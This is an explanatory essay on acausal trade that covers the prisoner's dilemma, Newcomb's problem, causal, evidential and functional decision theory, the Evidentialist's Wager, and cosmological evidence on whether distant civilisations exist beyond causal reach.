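# Acausal trade with distant minds, and whether it creates obligations for a civilisation that controls its region

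## What is acausal trade?

Acausal trade is a proposed form of cooperation between agents who can neither communicate with nor affect each other. Each does something the other wants because it expects the other to do the same. Each bases this expectation either on an ability to predict the other or on their reasoning being so similar that they will probably reach the same decision. The entry *Acausal trade* on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI research, adds that the two may have no direct evidence of each other's existence. The idea belongs to decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, and to game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Discussions of it usually assume a universe large enough to hold many civilisations that will never meet.

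### Two puzzles about choosing

The idea of acausal trade grew out of the prisoner's dilemma. *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation*, by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter (1983), credits Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood of the RAND Corporation with discovering the dilemma in 1950, and Albert Tucker with naming it. In a version from Hofstadter's (1985) *Metamagical Themas*, a rich institute writes to two strangers. Each must answer "cooperate" or "defect" without finding out who the other is. If both cooperate, each gets $3. If both defect, each gets $1. If they differ, the defector gets $5 and the cooperator nothing. Whatever the other person does, defecting pays more, by $2 if the other cooperates and by $1 if the other defects. But if both people reason this way, each gets $1 when they could have had $3.

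Now suppose the other player is an exact copy of the first, reading the same letter in a sealed room. The copy will write whatever the original writes, because both reason in the same way. The $5 and $0 outcomes are therefore impossible, and the players will get either $3 each or $1 each. But neither player's answer affects the other's, so causal decision theory, which ranks acts by their effects, still recommends defecting. Some of its rivals recommend cooperating.

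In *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, the philosopher John Leslie (1991) imagined a traveller who comes to what looks like a gigantic mirror, pushes a hand against it and feels flesh. The universe is symmetric, and the figure opposite is the traveller's perfect double. The traveller cannot throw the double's stone, but can make certain that the double throws one by throwing a stone too. Leslie called this "quasi-causing" and held that it guarantees results as well as ordinary causing does. A more recent term is acausal influence, the degree to which one agent's choice is evidence about, or logically settles, the choice of another agent whom it cannot causally affect.

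Newcomb's problem replaces the copy with a predictor. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take the opaque box alone or take both. The predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if, and only if, it predicted that the player would take that box alone. In Leslie's version, the player has faced the boxes twenty thousand times, and the predictor has been right every time. Taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more than taking the opaque box alone, since the money is already in place. Yet every round in which the player took only the opaque box paid $1,000,000, while every round in which the player took both paid $1,000.

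David Lewis argued in 1979 that the prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem, because a fellow prisoner who thinks as I do is a kind of prediction of me. Lewis nevertheless thought it rational to take both boxes, however reliable the predictor. Leslie disagreed, and thought even a crude likeness could be enough. Let *p* be the chance that the prediction is right. A player who treats the choice as evidence expects *p* × $1,000,000 from one box, and (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000 from both, so one box is better once *p* exceeds 0.5005. If the $1,000 shrinks to $1, the threshold falls to 0.5000005. Weak correlations can therefore count when the stakes are lopsided, which matters a good deal because nobody expects to find an exact copy of themselves running a distant civilisation. But the calculation assumes the disputed premise that a choice should count as evidence about what is already in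 the box, and someone who denies this will take both boxes at any value of *p*.

### Regions that cannot affect each other

A forum post, also titled *Acausal Trade*, contrasts a copy in the next room, whom the player can meet afterwards, with a copy in the next universe, whom the player can never meet. Meeting can also be impossible within our own universe.

Nothing travels faster than light, and the space between groups of galaxies is expanding. In the standard model of cosmology this expansion is accelerating, so light that leaves Earth today will never reach some galaxies. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord 2021) puts the limit at 16.5 billion light years, measured by where the galaxies are now. Astronomers can see out to 46.4 billion light years, because the oldest light set out when everything was closer together. Fewer than 5 per cent of the galaxies they can see are still within reach,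 and about three more become unreachable each year. In roughly 150 billion years, no group of galaxies held together by gravity will be able to affect any other.

If two civilisations exist now more than 33 billion light years apart, there is no place that both can affect from now on. If they are more than 125.8 billion light years apart, no event since the Big Bang could have affected both places, leaving aside any faster expansion that may have come before it. Minds that far apart could still resemble each other, but only because the same physics and logic apply in both places.

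These limits depend on continued acceleration. The boundary, called the future event horizon, exists only in an accelerating universe, as *Viaggiu holographic dark energy in light of DESI DR2* (2026) notes, and recent observations have made the future of the acceleration less certain. In *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025*, Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues (2025) combined a large galaxy survey with other data and found "compelling evidence" that dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, is decaying. In one of their models, the data favour, at 93.8 per cent, a transition that might end in the universe's collapse. *Intertwined Constraints in Extended Cosmologies* (2026) is more guarded. It finds that no single dataset accounts for the signal, but that the signal's strength varies with the data and methods researchers combine. If the acceleration stopped for good, Ord's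 finite limit on reachable galaxies could disappear.

So the standard model predicts permanent isolation, but this prediction may be wrong. Acausal trade does not need isolation to be permanent. It is enough that the two parties cannot hear from each other before they have to act, and at these distances exchanging messages would take billions of years anyway.

### A simple exchange

An example adapted from Caspar Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) involves two civilisations on either side of such a gap. The first cares only about reducing involuntary suffering. It has little left to reduce in its own region, and further effort there would gain it just 1 unit by its own measure. The second cares about art and about how interesting the world is. Its region is already full of interesting things, but also of wars, loneliness and blood sports that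 it has never bothered to stop.

Instead of earning 1 more unit for itself, the first civilisation could use the same effort to found a happy society of artists and scientists, which is worth 100 units to the second. Suppose the second could likewise give up 1 unit to relieve suffering, which is worth 100 units to the first. If each serves the other's aims instead of its own, each gets 100 units instead of 1. Economists call the difference of 99 units a gain from trade, meaning the amount by which a party does better, by its own values, than if everyone had pursued only their own aims. Neither side needs to compare its units with the other's, because each can weigh its own loss against its own gain.

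The first civilisation reasons that the second faces the same kind of problem and thinks about it in the same way, so if helping is the right conclusion, the second probably reaches it too. The first's decision to help therefore raises its estimate of the probability that the second helps, without causing the second to do so. Let *q* be the size of that increase. The exchange is worth making when 100*q* is greater than 1, that is, when *q* is above 1 per cent.

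Reputation, retaliation and courts can't deter either party from cheating, because none of them reaches across the gap between the two. But according to the Alignment Forum entry, a partner who can predict cooperation can also predict a last-minute betrayal, and will withhold its own help in response. If the partners merely think alike, a civilisation that decides to cheat can infer that its counterpart has probably done the same.

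The first civilisation will never see the suffering that the second relieves, or receive anything from it. If it cared only about its own citizens, the second could offer it nothing in return. The parties therefore need universe-wide values, meaning that they care about what happens anywhere, including places they can never reach. Oesterheld lists this among the preconditions of the scheme. *Commenting on MSR, Part 1*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), points out that many ethical theories give distance no moral weight, since suffering is bad for whoever undergoes it, wherever that happens. The Alignment Forum entry gives everyday examples: people are troubled by the suffering of the long dead, and by news that someone has destroyed an ancient artefact which, according to other reports, never existed. However, people can have such feelings without giving anything up, and a trade needs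 parties who would spend resources on what they care about.

### How the idea developed

In 1983 Hofstadter tried the dilemma on twenty friends, with prizes from *Scientific American*. Each sent in a single C or D, which counted as their move against each of the other nineteen at the payoffs given above. Each would get $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected. Hofstadter thought they should clearly cooperate. He argued that if there is a rational choice, every rational player will make it, just as two schoolchildren who have never met will both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13. A player should therefore compare only the outcomes where everyone makes the same choice, and cooperate because that pays more. He called a group of reasoners superrational when each is rational, relies on the others to be rational, relies on them to rely on everyone else, and so on.

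Fourteen of Hofstadter's friends defected and six cooperated, which gave the defectors $43 each and the cooperators $15. Even the cooperators disappointed him, since one had tossed a coin and another did not want to appear in print as a defector. Superrationality did badly as a description of how clever people behave. The test was less informative about what people should do when they know that they reason alike, because the letter had not made clear that they did. Hofstadter later wished that it had stressed the players' rationality.

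Drescher (2006), in *Good and Real*, developed the idea further under the name "subjunctive reciprocity". According to Oesterheld, who knew of no fuller treatment, Drescher saw it as a broad justification for altruistic behaviour and noticed that the person one helps need not be the person who helps in return. But Drescher applied the idea only to agents on Earth. Members of LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, often recommended the book, according to a *Transcript* of a talk Drescher gave in 2009.

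The name "acausal trade" took hold there. The EA Forum's *Acausal trade* dates the LessWrong wiki's article on the subject to March 2012. LessWrong's staff later reposted the article as *Gems from the wiki acausal trade* and credited most of the work to Joshua Fox. In August 2017 Oesterheld combined superrationality with cosmology. A large enough universe probably contains agents who want different things from us but make decisions as we do, so if we help their values here, that is evidence that they help ours elsewhere. Oesterheld called this multiverse-wide superrationality, and it is now called evidential cooperation in large worlds, or ECL.

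### Prediction, similarity and possible minds

Writers have used "acausal trade" for arrangements that make quite different demands on the people or machines involved.

One way to trade acausally is to predict what a particular partner will do. Each party has a model of the other, perhaps its source code, and cooperates only if it predicts from this model that the other will cooperate too. The two need not have similar aims or ways of thinking. Oesterheld explains that this creates a loop, because what the second party will do depends on what it expects the first to do, which depends in turn on what the second will do. Computer scientists have shown that some programs can resolve this loop. Predicting a partner this well is far beyond human ability, so discussions of it usually concern superintelligent AI systems.

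An agent can rely on similarity alone, without modelling the other party. It uses its own decision to predict what everyone who decides in the same way will do, and humans could in principle do this now. CLR notes that the correlation has to extend to agents with different goals, which is far from obvious. A distant twin who already shares the agent's universe-wide values will promote them anyway and has nothing further to offer. Oesterheld regards cooperation from similarity as a special case of acausal trade, whereas CLR warns readers not to lump the two together. They agree on how the mechanism works, and the broad sense of "acausal trade" includes cooperation from similarity.

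A trader can also deal with minds that may not exist. The Alignment Forum entry describes two agents, one that values time and one that values space, either of which might find itself in a region rich in what the other wants. An agent in that position estimates the probability that a suitable partner exists and scales its favours to match. It still needs prediction or similarity to give it some reason to think that the partner, if real, would respond in kind. In the exchange above, a one-in-ten chance that the other civilisation exists would cut the expected return to a tenth, so *q* would have to exceed 10 per cent.

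Doubt of that sort simply lowers the expected value of a trade. Trading with a mind we know does not exist, because it could have existed and would have done the same for us, is a much larger step. The entry's phrase "impossible possible worlds" allows for this too, but someone can accept trades with minds that may not exist and still reject trades with minds known not to exist.

### Control and influence

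A civilisation's controlled region is the part of space in which it can reliably bring about what it chooses. Humanity's is, for now, not much more than the surface of one planet. A civilisation can influence, but not control, a larger region, including places that its signals or spacecraft can reach but that it cannot supervise. On Ord's figures, a spacecraft leaving Earth today, even at the speed of light, could go at most 8.2 billion light years and still get a report home. It could travel up to twice that distance, but nobody at home would learn what it did beyond the first 8.2 billion light years.

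Any influence a civilisation has beyond 16.5 billion light years is acausal. It cannot inspect what happens there, correct it or punish anyone for it. If acausal trade works, the civilisation has only the region it controls to offer, and it trades by acting there in a way that gives it reason to expect certain behaviour in other regions.

Acausal influence might give a civilisation that controls its region only reasons of self-interest, like those for accepting any good bargain, or it might create a duty to distant minds that holds even when the bargain is poor. The civilisation also decides which kinds of mind will come to exist in its region, possibly including digital minds, which run on computers and may have interests that matter morally. Distant civilisations may care which kinds it creates, and it has to decide how much weight, if any, to give their wishes.

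## Which theories of rational choice make it possible?

Acausal trade requires that an agent's choice can give it reason to expect things the choice does not cause. Decision theorists disagree about whether a choice can do this. Under causal, evidential and functional decision theory, an agent multiplies the value of each possible result by a probability, adds up the products and picks the act with the highest total. The disagreement is over which probability to use.

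### Three ways to value an act

Let *a* be an act, let *s* be one of the ways the rest of the world might be, and let V(*a*, *s*) be how good it is, by the agent's own values, to do *a* when *s* holds. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, sets the three formulas side by side. Slightly simplified, they are:

- Evidential decision theory (EDT): value of *a* = the sum over all *s* of P(*s* | *a*) × V(*a*, *s*)
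- Causal decision theory (CDT): value of *a* = the sum over all *s* of P(*s* would hold if I did *a*) × V(*a*, *s*)
- Functional decision theory (FDT): value of *a* = the sum over all *s* of P(*s* would hold if my decision procedure gave the output *a*) × V(*a*, *s*)

An agent using EDT assumes that it performs an act and updates the probability of anything for which the act is evidence. Under CDT, the agent leaves the probability of anything the act cannot affect unchanged. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) introduced FDT, which resembles CDT except that the agent imagines changing the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs, instead of changing one bodily movement. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) summarises this as "Choose the way you would like all instances of your decision function to behave."

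In the prisoner's dilemma with Hofstadter's payoffs, the players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. If a player thinks the other will make the same choice with probability *p*, cooperating has an expected payoff of 3*p*, and defecting has an expected payoff of *p* + 5(1 − *p*), or 5 − 4*p*. Under EDT the player cooperates when 3*p* exceeds 5 − 4*p*, which happens when *p* is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. The player therefore cooperates with an exact copy (3 against 1) but defects against someone who matches only 60 per cent of the time (1.8 against 2.6).

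CDT uses the probability *c* that the other player cooperates, rather than *p*, and *c* is the same whichever act the player is considering. Cooperating is worth 3*c*, and defecting is worth 5*c* + (1 − *c*), or 1 + 4*c*. Defecting is therefore better by 1 + *c*, for any value of *c*. A player who knows that the other is an exact copy can work out that the copy will defect too, but still has no reason under CDT to cooperate.

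FDT agrees with EDT about the exact copy. With a less similar partner, FDT's recommendation depends on why the two choices match. Suppose the other player runs the same decision procedure with probability *k*, and otherwise is as likely to cooperate as to defect. Under FDT, cooperating is worth 3*k* + 1.5(1 − *k*) and defecting is worth *k* + 3(1 − *k*), so cooperation wins when *k* is above 3/7. When *k* is 3/7, the players' choices match 5/7 of the time, which is also the threshold under EDT. But if their choices matched equally often only because they had similar upbringings, and not because they reasoned in the same way, FDT would give no reason to cooperate.

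### Lewis's argument

A threshold of 71 per cent would rule out most strangers, but the threshold depends on the payoffs. *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis 1979) restates the dilemma using Newcomb's boxes. Each of two separated prisoners may take $1,000 from a transparent box, and each also receives $1,000,000 if and only if the other leaves their own $1,000 untouched. As in Newcomb's problem, the $1,000 is certain, and nothing a prisoner does can affect whether they receive the million.

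Lewis argued that the other prisoner doesn't need to have predicted anything. It is enough that some process takes place from which someone could have predicted the choice, and that process may run before, during or after the choice. The best such process is a replica of the agent in a replica of the agent's situation. The replica might consist of flesh and blood, bits in a computer or beads on an abacus, and another prisoner is the replica that happens to be available. For acausal trade, this means that a civilisation that has never thought about us can still be evidence about us, and we can be evidence about it.

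Even a poor replica can be enough. Lewis showed that theories like EDT favour leaving the thousand once the replica's average reliability exceeds (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. This is the general form of the 0.5005 threshold for Newcomb's boxes. In the exchange between the civilisation that wants less suffering and the one that wants more art, *r* is 1/100, so the required reliability is 50.5 per cent, which is equivalent to the earlier 1 per cent condition.

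Lewis would take the thousand anyway, and the standard objection is that people who reason as he does end up poorer. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, replies that for almost any two theories there are cases where each does better on average, and describes a series of choices in which followers of EDT predictably do worse than followers of CDT. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) argues that writers often claim one theory outperforms another without defining good performance. EDT does better if the measure is how agents of each type fare over many Newcomb problems, while CDT does better if it is how much an agent gets given what is already in the boxes. It is hard to choose between these measures without already favouring one of the theories.

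### Does EDT only manage the news?

The best-known objection to EDT concerns an imaginary lesion that makes people love smoking and also causes a fatal cancer. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, 99 per cent of people with the lesion get the cancer, against 1 per cent of people without it, and smoking itself does no harm. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping cancer $1,000,000. If smoking is a perfect sign of the lesion, an agent who reasons evidentially expects $990,000 from abstaining and $11,000 from smoking, and so abstains. The figures are the same for one box and two boxes when Newcomb's predictor is 99 per cent reliable. But abstaining cannot remove a lesion, so the agent gives up a pleasure merely to avoid a bad omen. Lewis complained in 1981 that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational".

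The philosopher Ellery Eells answered with what people now call the tickle defence. A lesion can influence a choice only through something in the agent's mind, such as an urge for a cigarette. An agent who has noticed the urge already has the bad news, and lighting the cigarette adds nothing to it. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, explains the defence, using a gene instead of a lesion, as a matter of one variable screening off another:

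P(cancer | urge and smoking) = P(cancer | urge and no smoking)

Once the agent takes the urge into account, smoking is no longer evidence of cancer, and an agent who follows EDT can smoke.

Supporters of acausal trade should be careful with this defence, because it may also undermine the case for trade. Yudkowsky and Soares note that one can use Eells's argument to build a version of EDT that takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. If self-knowledge reveals everything that links a player's choice to the prediction, the choice itself adds no evidence, and the same would be true of a distant twin. An agent can smoke and still cooperate only if its link to the twin differs in kind from its link to the lesion. It plausibly does, because people can notice an urge before they decide but can't know the conclusion of their reasoning until they reach it, and a copy shares that conclusion. I don't expect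 this difference to justify cooperation in every case, though.

If a civilisation resembles ours only in general temperament, its members and ours could discover that temperament by introspection before choosing anything, and neither side would then learn anything new from its choice. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, notes that critics think attempts to reconcile evidential and causal decision theory with this kind of argument have failed.

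Yudkowsky and Soares, who reject EDT, advise philosophers to stop using the smoking lesion case. If everyone in a population followed EDT, nobody would smoke, so smoking could not be a sign of the lesion. They prefer a blackmail case. A householder hears a rumour of termites that would cost $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor, who knows whether the rumour is true, sends a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor sends it only if there are no termites and the householder will pay, or there are termites and the householder will refuse. Given the letter, paying would prove that there are no termites, so a follower of EDT pays, even though paying has no effect on whether there are termites. The tickle defence does not help here, because noticing one's own urges makes no difference.

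*Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) offers a counterexample that needs no predictor. Kidnappers toss a fair coin in private. On heads they will free their prisoner, John, and on tails they will torture him. Before he learns the result, John goes through two rounds in a cell. In each round a light flashes, green with 90 per cent probability if the coin landed heads, and red with 90 per cent probability if it landed tails. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to ensure the light is red in any later round. The kidnappers then erase his memory of the round. John now sees red, and he is sure that he always makes the same choice when he does.

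If John is someone who doesn't pay, the red light means a 90 per cent chance of torture. If he is someone who pays, he might be in the second round, looking at a light that he rigged himself, or at a red light that followed a green one. One green light and one red light leave the chance of torture at 50 per cent. His estimate is therefore between 50 and 90 per cent, and under EDT he pays a dollar for this lower estimate. But the coin has already landed, so paying only makes the light less informative. Under both CDT and FDT he keeps his dollar.

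The argument depends on how John should reason when he does not know which round he is in. Some philosophers hold that seeing red now tells him only that he sees red at least once, and on that view paying does not improve his estimate. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge this, and also that EDT would probably give a different answer if it required John to be content with his choice once he had made it. So a defender of EDT can answer the argument, though the answers have drawbacks. Either way, the example does not count against cooperating with a copy, because John's dollar changes only what he learns, while a copy's cooperation is worth money to the other player. FDT recommends cooperating with the copy but does not recommend that John pay.

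### What if the procedure had given another answer?

FDT can separate these cases because it ignores correlations that do not run through the decision procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares compare a player and a copy to two calculators working out 6288 + 1048. Both will show 7336, even if they differ in design and are on opposite sides of the universe. Two species could likewise arrive independently at the same theory of how to choose. A lesion does not run the agent's decision procedure, so an agent following FDT smokes in the lesion case, and by the same rule it cooperates with its copy.

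The difficulty is the "if" in the formula. A procedure that outputs "cooperate" on a given input does so by logical necessity, just as 6288 + 1048 must equal 7336. To evaluate defecting, the agent has to suppose that the procedure outputs "defect", which is mathematically false. Schwarz's referee critique, *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), points out that anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If FDT recommended two boxes, the opaque box would be empty, but it would also contain a million. It is also unclear what else the agent should suppose to be different, such as the procedure's answers to other problems.

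Yudkowsky and Soares agree that this is FDT's main drawback compared with CDT. Their formula assumes a map of what depends on the decision procedure, and they say that how to build such a map from observation is perhaps the theory's largest open problem. But they regard the difficulty as technical. Mathematicians comfortably reason about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though it may be necessarily true, and an agent only needs to work out how other people's predictions and choices would differ if its procedure gave a different output. The comparison works best for an agent that is still deliberating, since it does not yet know which supposition is false.

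Kocurek, who favours CDT, also thinks the problem can be solved. "My decision procedure" can mean whatever procedure I happen to use, rather than a particular mathematical function. Supposing that it gives another output then means supposing that I use a different procedure, which is possible. This reading suits humans, who rarely know what procedure they follow, but not an artificial agent that can read its own source code. For such agents, Kocurek suggests treating the impossible supposition as a change in how the agent interprets its own terms. Levinstein and Soares (2020) defend FDT in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, published in a leading philosophy journal, but they too accept that FDT needs a better theory of such suppositions.

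FDT also lacks a generally accepted test for when two agents run the same procedure, and this gap may matter more for dealings with distant civilisations. Two copies of one program clearly do, but humans and aliens with different brains, languages and institutions might do so at one level of description and not at another. Under FDT, the case for cooperating then depends on the level one picks. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* gives up on defining sameness in the abstract and sets impossible suppositions aside altogether. According to MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, many people in the rationality community take FDT very seriously while academic decision theorists do not. Such gaps may be part of the reason.

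Schwarz also described a case in which FDT seems to go wrong by taking account of a decision the agent can't causally affect. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had recommended against having children, the man might well not exist, and he is glad to exist. FDT therefore tells him to have children and be miserable, even though his father made his decision long ago. Anyone who uses FDT to link our choices to those of distant minds has to accept this result or explain why the two cases differ.

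### The Evidentialist's Wager

Someone who has followed these disputes may reasonably be unsure which theory is right. In *The Evidentialist's Wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues argue that an unsure person who cares about others should usually act as EDT recommends, even if they think CDT is much more likely to be true.

Their main example replaces Newcomb's money with medicine. Box A holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. Box B holds ten doses if a predictor with 99 per cent accuracy expected the agent to take only box B, and is otherwise empty. Under CDT, taking both boxes saves one more life than taking only box B. Under EDT, taking only box B saves an expected 9.9 lives and taking both saves 1.1, so taking only box B is better by 8.8 lives.

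Suppose that many other agents face the same choice, and that this agent's taking one box makes each of them one percentage point more likely to do so. Under EDT, each adds 0.01 × 8.8, or 0.088 lives, to the stakes. Under CDT they add nothing, because the agent has no effect on them. Someone who gives EDT a probability of 1 per cent and CDT 99 per cent should take one box once the stakes under EDT exceed 99 lives, since 1 per cent of 99 lives equals 99 per cent of the one life at stake under CDT. The stakes reach that level with 1,025 such agents. MacAskill and colleagues consider their figures conservative, and cite an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that Earth alone could sustain 10<sup>16</sup> future lives.

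The sum assumes that one can compare a life saved according to EDT with a life saved according to CDT. Such comparisons cause serious trouble when people are unsure between moral theories, which may value quite different things. MacAskill and colleagues argue that decision theories are easier to compare because they disagree only about probabilities. The value of a saved life comes from the agent's moral views, so it stays the same whichever decision theory is true. They also describe a case where this way of comparing does not favour EDT. An agent can take $10,000 for a good charity, and may also get $20,000 from an opaque box. An evil twin faces the same problem with half the sums, always makes the same choice, and gives the proceeds to a cause that exactly undoes the charity's work. The stakes are $10,000 under CDT, but under EDT the twin reduces them from $9,600 to $4,800.

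The Wager also assumes that people should hedge between decision theories. To support this, MacAskill and colleagues imagine that the transparent box holds a stick of gum and the opaque box may hold a million doses of the cure. Almost nobody would risk the doses for the gum, however sure they were of CDT. If instead the transparent box holds a million doses, and the opaque box may hold another million and some gum, taking both seems right. In a study they ran with others, people were more likely to take one box when more was at stake under EDT. But a rule for hedging is itself a kind of decision theory, so one can also be unsure about that rule, and about any further rule for handling that uncertainty. They call this regress a major challenge and assume for the sake of argument that it has a solution.

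The argument for taking one box also requires that agents who tend to choose as we do outnumber those who tend to choose the opposite. If the opposite kind were more common, EDT would recommend taking both boxes, and the Wager would support that instead. MacAskill and colleagues think that an exact balance would be a striking coincidence, and that we should expect others to resemble us unless we have reason to think ourselves special.

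Perhaps the most troubling objection is that the argument works almost as well with a tiny credence in EDT. At a credence of one in a million, about 11 million weakly correlated agents would be enough, and at one in a trillion, about 11 trillion, which is still far fewer than 10<sup>16</sup>. Someone practically certain that EDT is false would still have to follow it. Philosophers compare such reasoning to handing your wallet to a stranger who promises an astronomical reward, because there is a tiny chance the promise is true.

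This is a good objection to using the Wager on someone who has almost no doubt about CDT. It has much less force for someone who gives EDT a probability of 10 or 20 per cent, and that range seems more reasonable than one in a trillion, since well-informed philosophers still defend EDT. Weak correlation also doesn't by itself make a large effect unlikely. If each of a billion agents independently becomes one percentage point more likely to cooperate, it is practically certain that millions more will do so. The agent faces a gamble only if there is a 1 per cent chance of influencing all of them together and a 99 per cent chance of influencing none.

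The same reasoning applies to the exchange between the two civilisations. A civilisation that helps gives up 1 unit whichever theory is true, and gets an expected return of 100*q* only if EDT is true, where *q* is the increase in the probability that its partner helps. If *e* is its credence in EDT, helping is worthwhile when 100*qe* exceeds 1. With *q* at 10 per cent, *e* must be above 10 per cent. Doubt about decision theory lowers the value of the trade in the same way as doubt about whether the partner exists, and more partners can make up for either.

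MacAskill and colleagues extend the Wager to FDT, which also makes other agents' choices relevant. They also extend it to infinite universes, where it needs further assumptions about how to compare infinite values. They do not show that the Wager favours trade, because the agents in their example all have the same goal, saving more lives.

### What each theory permits

A civilisation that follows causal decision theory (CDT) can relieve suffering in its own region because it cares about suffering, but it has no reason to found a society of artists in the hope that someone beyond its reach will relieve suffering in return. In Newcomb's problem, a follower of CDT would commit itself to taking one box if it could do so before the predictor examined it, because the commitment would cause a favourable prediction. Civilisations that can never affect each other cannot use commitments in this way,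 because a commitment has no effects beyond the range of light signals.

Schwarz suggests changing what agents care about instead of how they decide. If each prisoner cares as much about the other's sentence as about their own, staying silent is best even under CDT. A civilisation that valued strangers' aims for their own sake would also promote those aims, but this would be generosity rather than trade, because it would do so whether or not the strangers ever helped. Treutlein (2023) points out in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* that some unusual versions of CDT do recommend cooperating with an identical agent.

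Under evidential decision theory (EDT), we can trade with anyone whose choice is correlated with ours, whatever the cause of the correlation. This includes minds that have never modelled us and would not understand our reasoning. But if a civilisation learned for certain what its partner had done, its own choice would no longer be evidence about the partner, and under EDT it would go back to serving its own aims. Learning enough about itself could have the same effect. Similarly, in the smoking lesion problem, someone who has noticed their urge to smoke may learn nothing more about whether they have the lesion from choosing to smoke.

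Under FDT, a civilisation can trade with others that run its decision procedure or have an accurate model of it. In the policy-based form of FDT that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, as in updateless decision theory, a civilisation may keep its side of a bargain even after learning what the other side did. Resemblance in anything other than decision procedure does not make trade possible under FDT. Suppose evolution has made a distant species as cooperative as ours, but its members act from inherited custom and never reason about what to do. If their behaviour is correlated with our choices even after we account for our own temperament, they could be trading partners under EDT but not under FDT, because nothing they do depends on our decision procedure.

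## Do the distant minds exist, and does it matter if there are infinitely many?

A civilisation that accepts evidential decision theory (EDT) or functional decision theory (FDT) can trade acausally only if there are distant minds to trade with. *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) gives several independent reasons to think that advanced civilisations exist beyond our reach. Some of these reasons are much better supported by evidence than others, and they suggest different kinds of mind.

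### How big is space?

The best-supported reason to think distant minds exist is the size of the universe. Bostrom notes that space is infinite if it is flat or open, looks much the same everywhere, and does not join up with itself. It would then contain infinitely many civilisations. Cosmologists can test the first condition by measuring the curvature of space, written Ω<sub>K</sub>, which is zero if space is flat, positive if it is open, and negative if it is closed. Closed space curves back on itself like the surface of a ball, so its volume is finite.

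*Cosmology since the first Astro/Cosmo Moriond meeting* (2026) gives a curvature value of 0.001 ± 0.002, based on satellite measurements of the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light in the universe. Newer data slightly favour an open universe. *SPT-3G D1* (2025) combined measurements of the microwave background with a map of galaxies from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) and found 0.0027 ± 0.0012, about 2.5 standard deviations from flat. *Cosmological constraints from a joint DESI DR1 Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026) reports a gap of 2.4 standard deviations, which falls below 2 with a different analysis of the microwave background. *Intertwined Constraints in Extended Cosmologies* reports 2.2, and much less if dark energy can change over time.

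Turner, Dhawan and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing the spatially flat Universe*, used three collections of exploding stars instead of the background light and got values between 0.22 and 0.33, with errors of roughly 0.1 to 0.15. When they left out the nearer stars, the preference for an open universe weakened, and for one collection the estimate turned negative. They note that data from the Planck satellite alone had earlier suggested a closed universe. *The open-Universe signal* (2026) attributes the whole hint of an open universe to the choice of model. Space is very nearly flat, but nobody yet knows whether it is slightly open or slightly closed.

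This uncertainty matters less than one might expect. If Ω<sub>K</sub> were −0.003, two standard errors below the satellite estimate, space would be finite but still roughly 800 times the volume we can see. It might contain many civilisations or only ours. Bostrom thinks it arguably unlikely that the visible universe contains anyone else, and if civilisations arise in fewer than one in 800 volumes of that size, we may well be alone.

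Measurements of curvature also cannot establish Bostrom's other two conditions. Flat space can be finite if it joins up with itself, as in an old video game where a spaceship leaves the screen at the right and comes back at the left. And matter may thin out beyond what we can see. So an infinite universe is a reasonable extrapolation from the evidence, but it will probably remain an extrapolation.

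If the extrapolation is right, every kind of partner that physics allows exists somewhere. The philosopher Knutzen, in *Every History*, argues that in an infinite space filled with matter, any finite course of events with a probability above zero happens somewhere, because there are infinitely many opportunities for it to happen. Some regions would contain near-copies of Earth whose inhabitants are making the same decisions as us. Others would contain civilisations that reason as we do but want different things, which are the partners acausal trade needs.

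### Other universes and other branches

Many cosmologists think the early universe went through inflation, a burst of extremely rapid expansion. In some versions of the theory, inflation never ends everywhere at once and keeps producing "bubble universes", each of which may itself be infinite. Inflation explains why space is so nearly flat, but *Intertwined Constraints in Extended Cosmologies* finds no sign of the gravitational waves that inflation should have produced. The waves may be too faint to detect. Even firm evidence of inflation would not show that it continues elsewhere, so the case for bubble universes is weaker than the case for a very large space.

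String theory, an attempt to unify the laws of physics, seems to allow a vast number of stable states of empty space. Bostrom notes that each might correspond to a universe, whose physical constants or laws could differ from ours. No observation supports this yet. Minds in such universes would share our logic and mathematics, but they might not share our chemistry or have evolved as we did. Any link between their choices and ours would have to come from reasoning alone.

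Under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a quantum event happens, each in a separate branch of reality. Branches that recently split from ours would contain people almost exactly like us. No experiment has distinguished this interpretation from its main rivals, so physicists who accept it do so largely for its simplicity.

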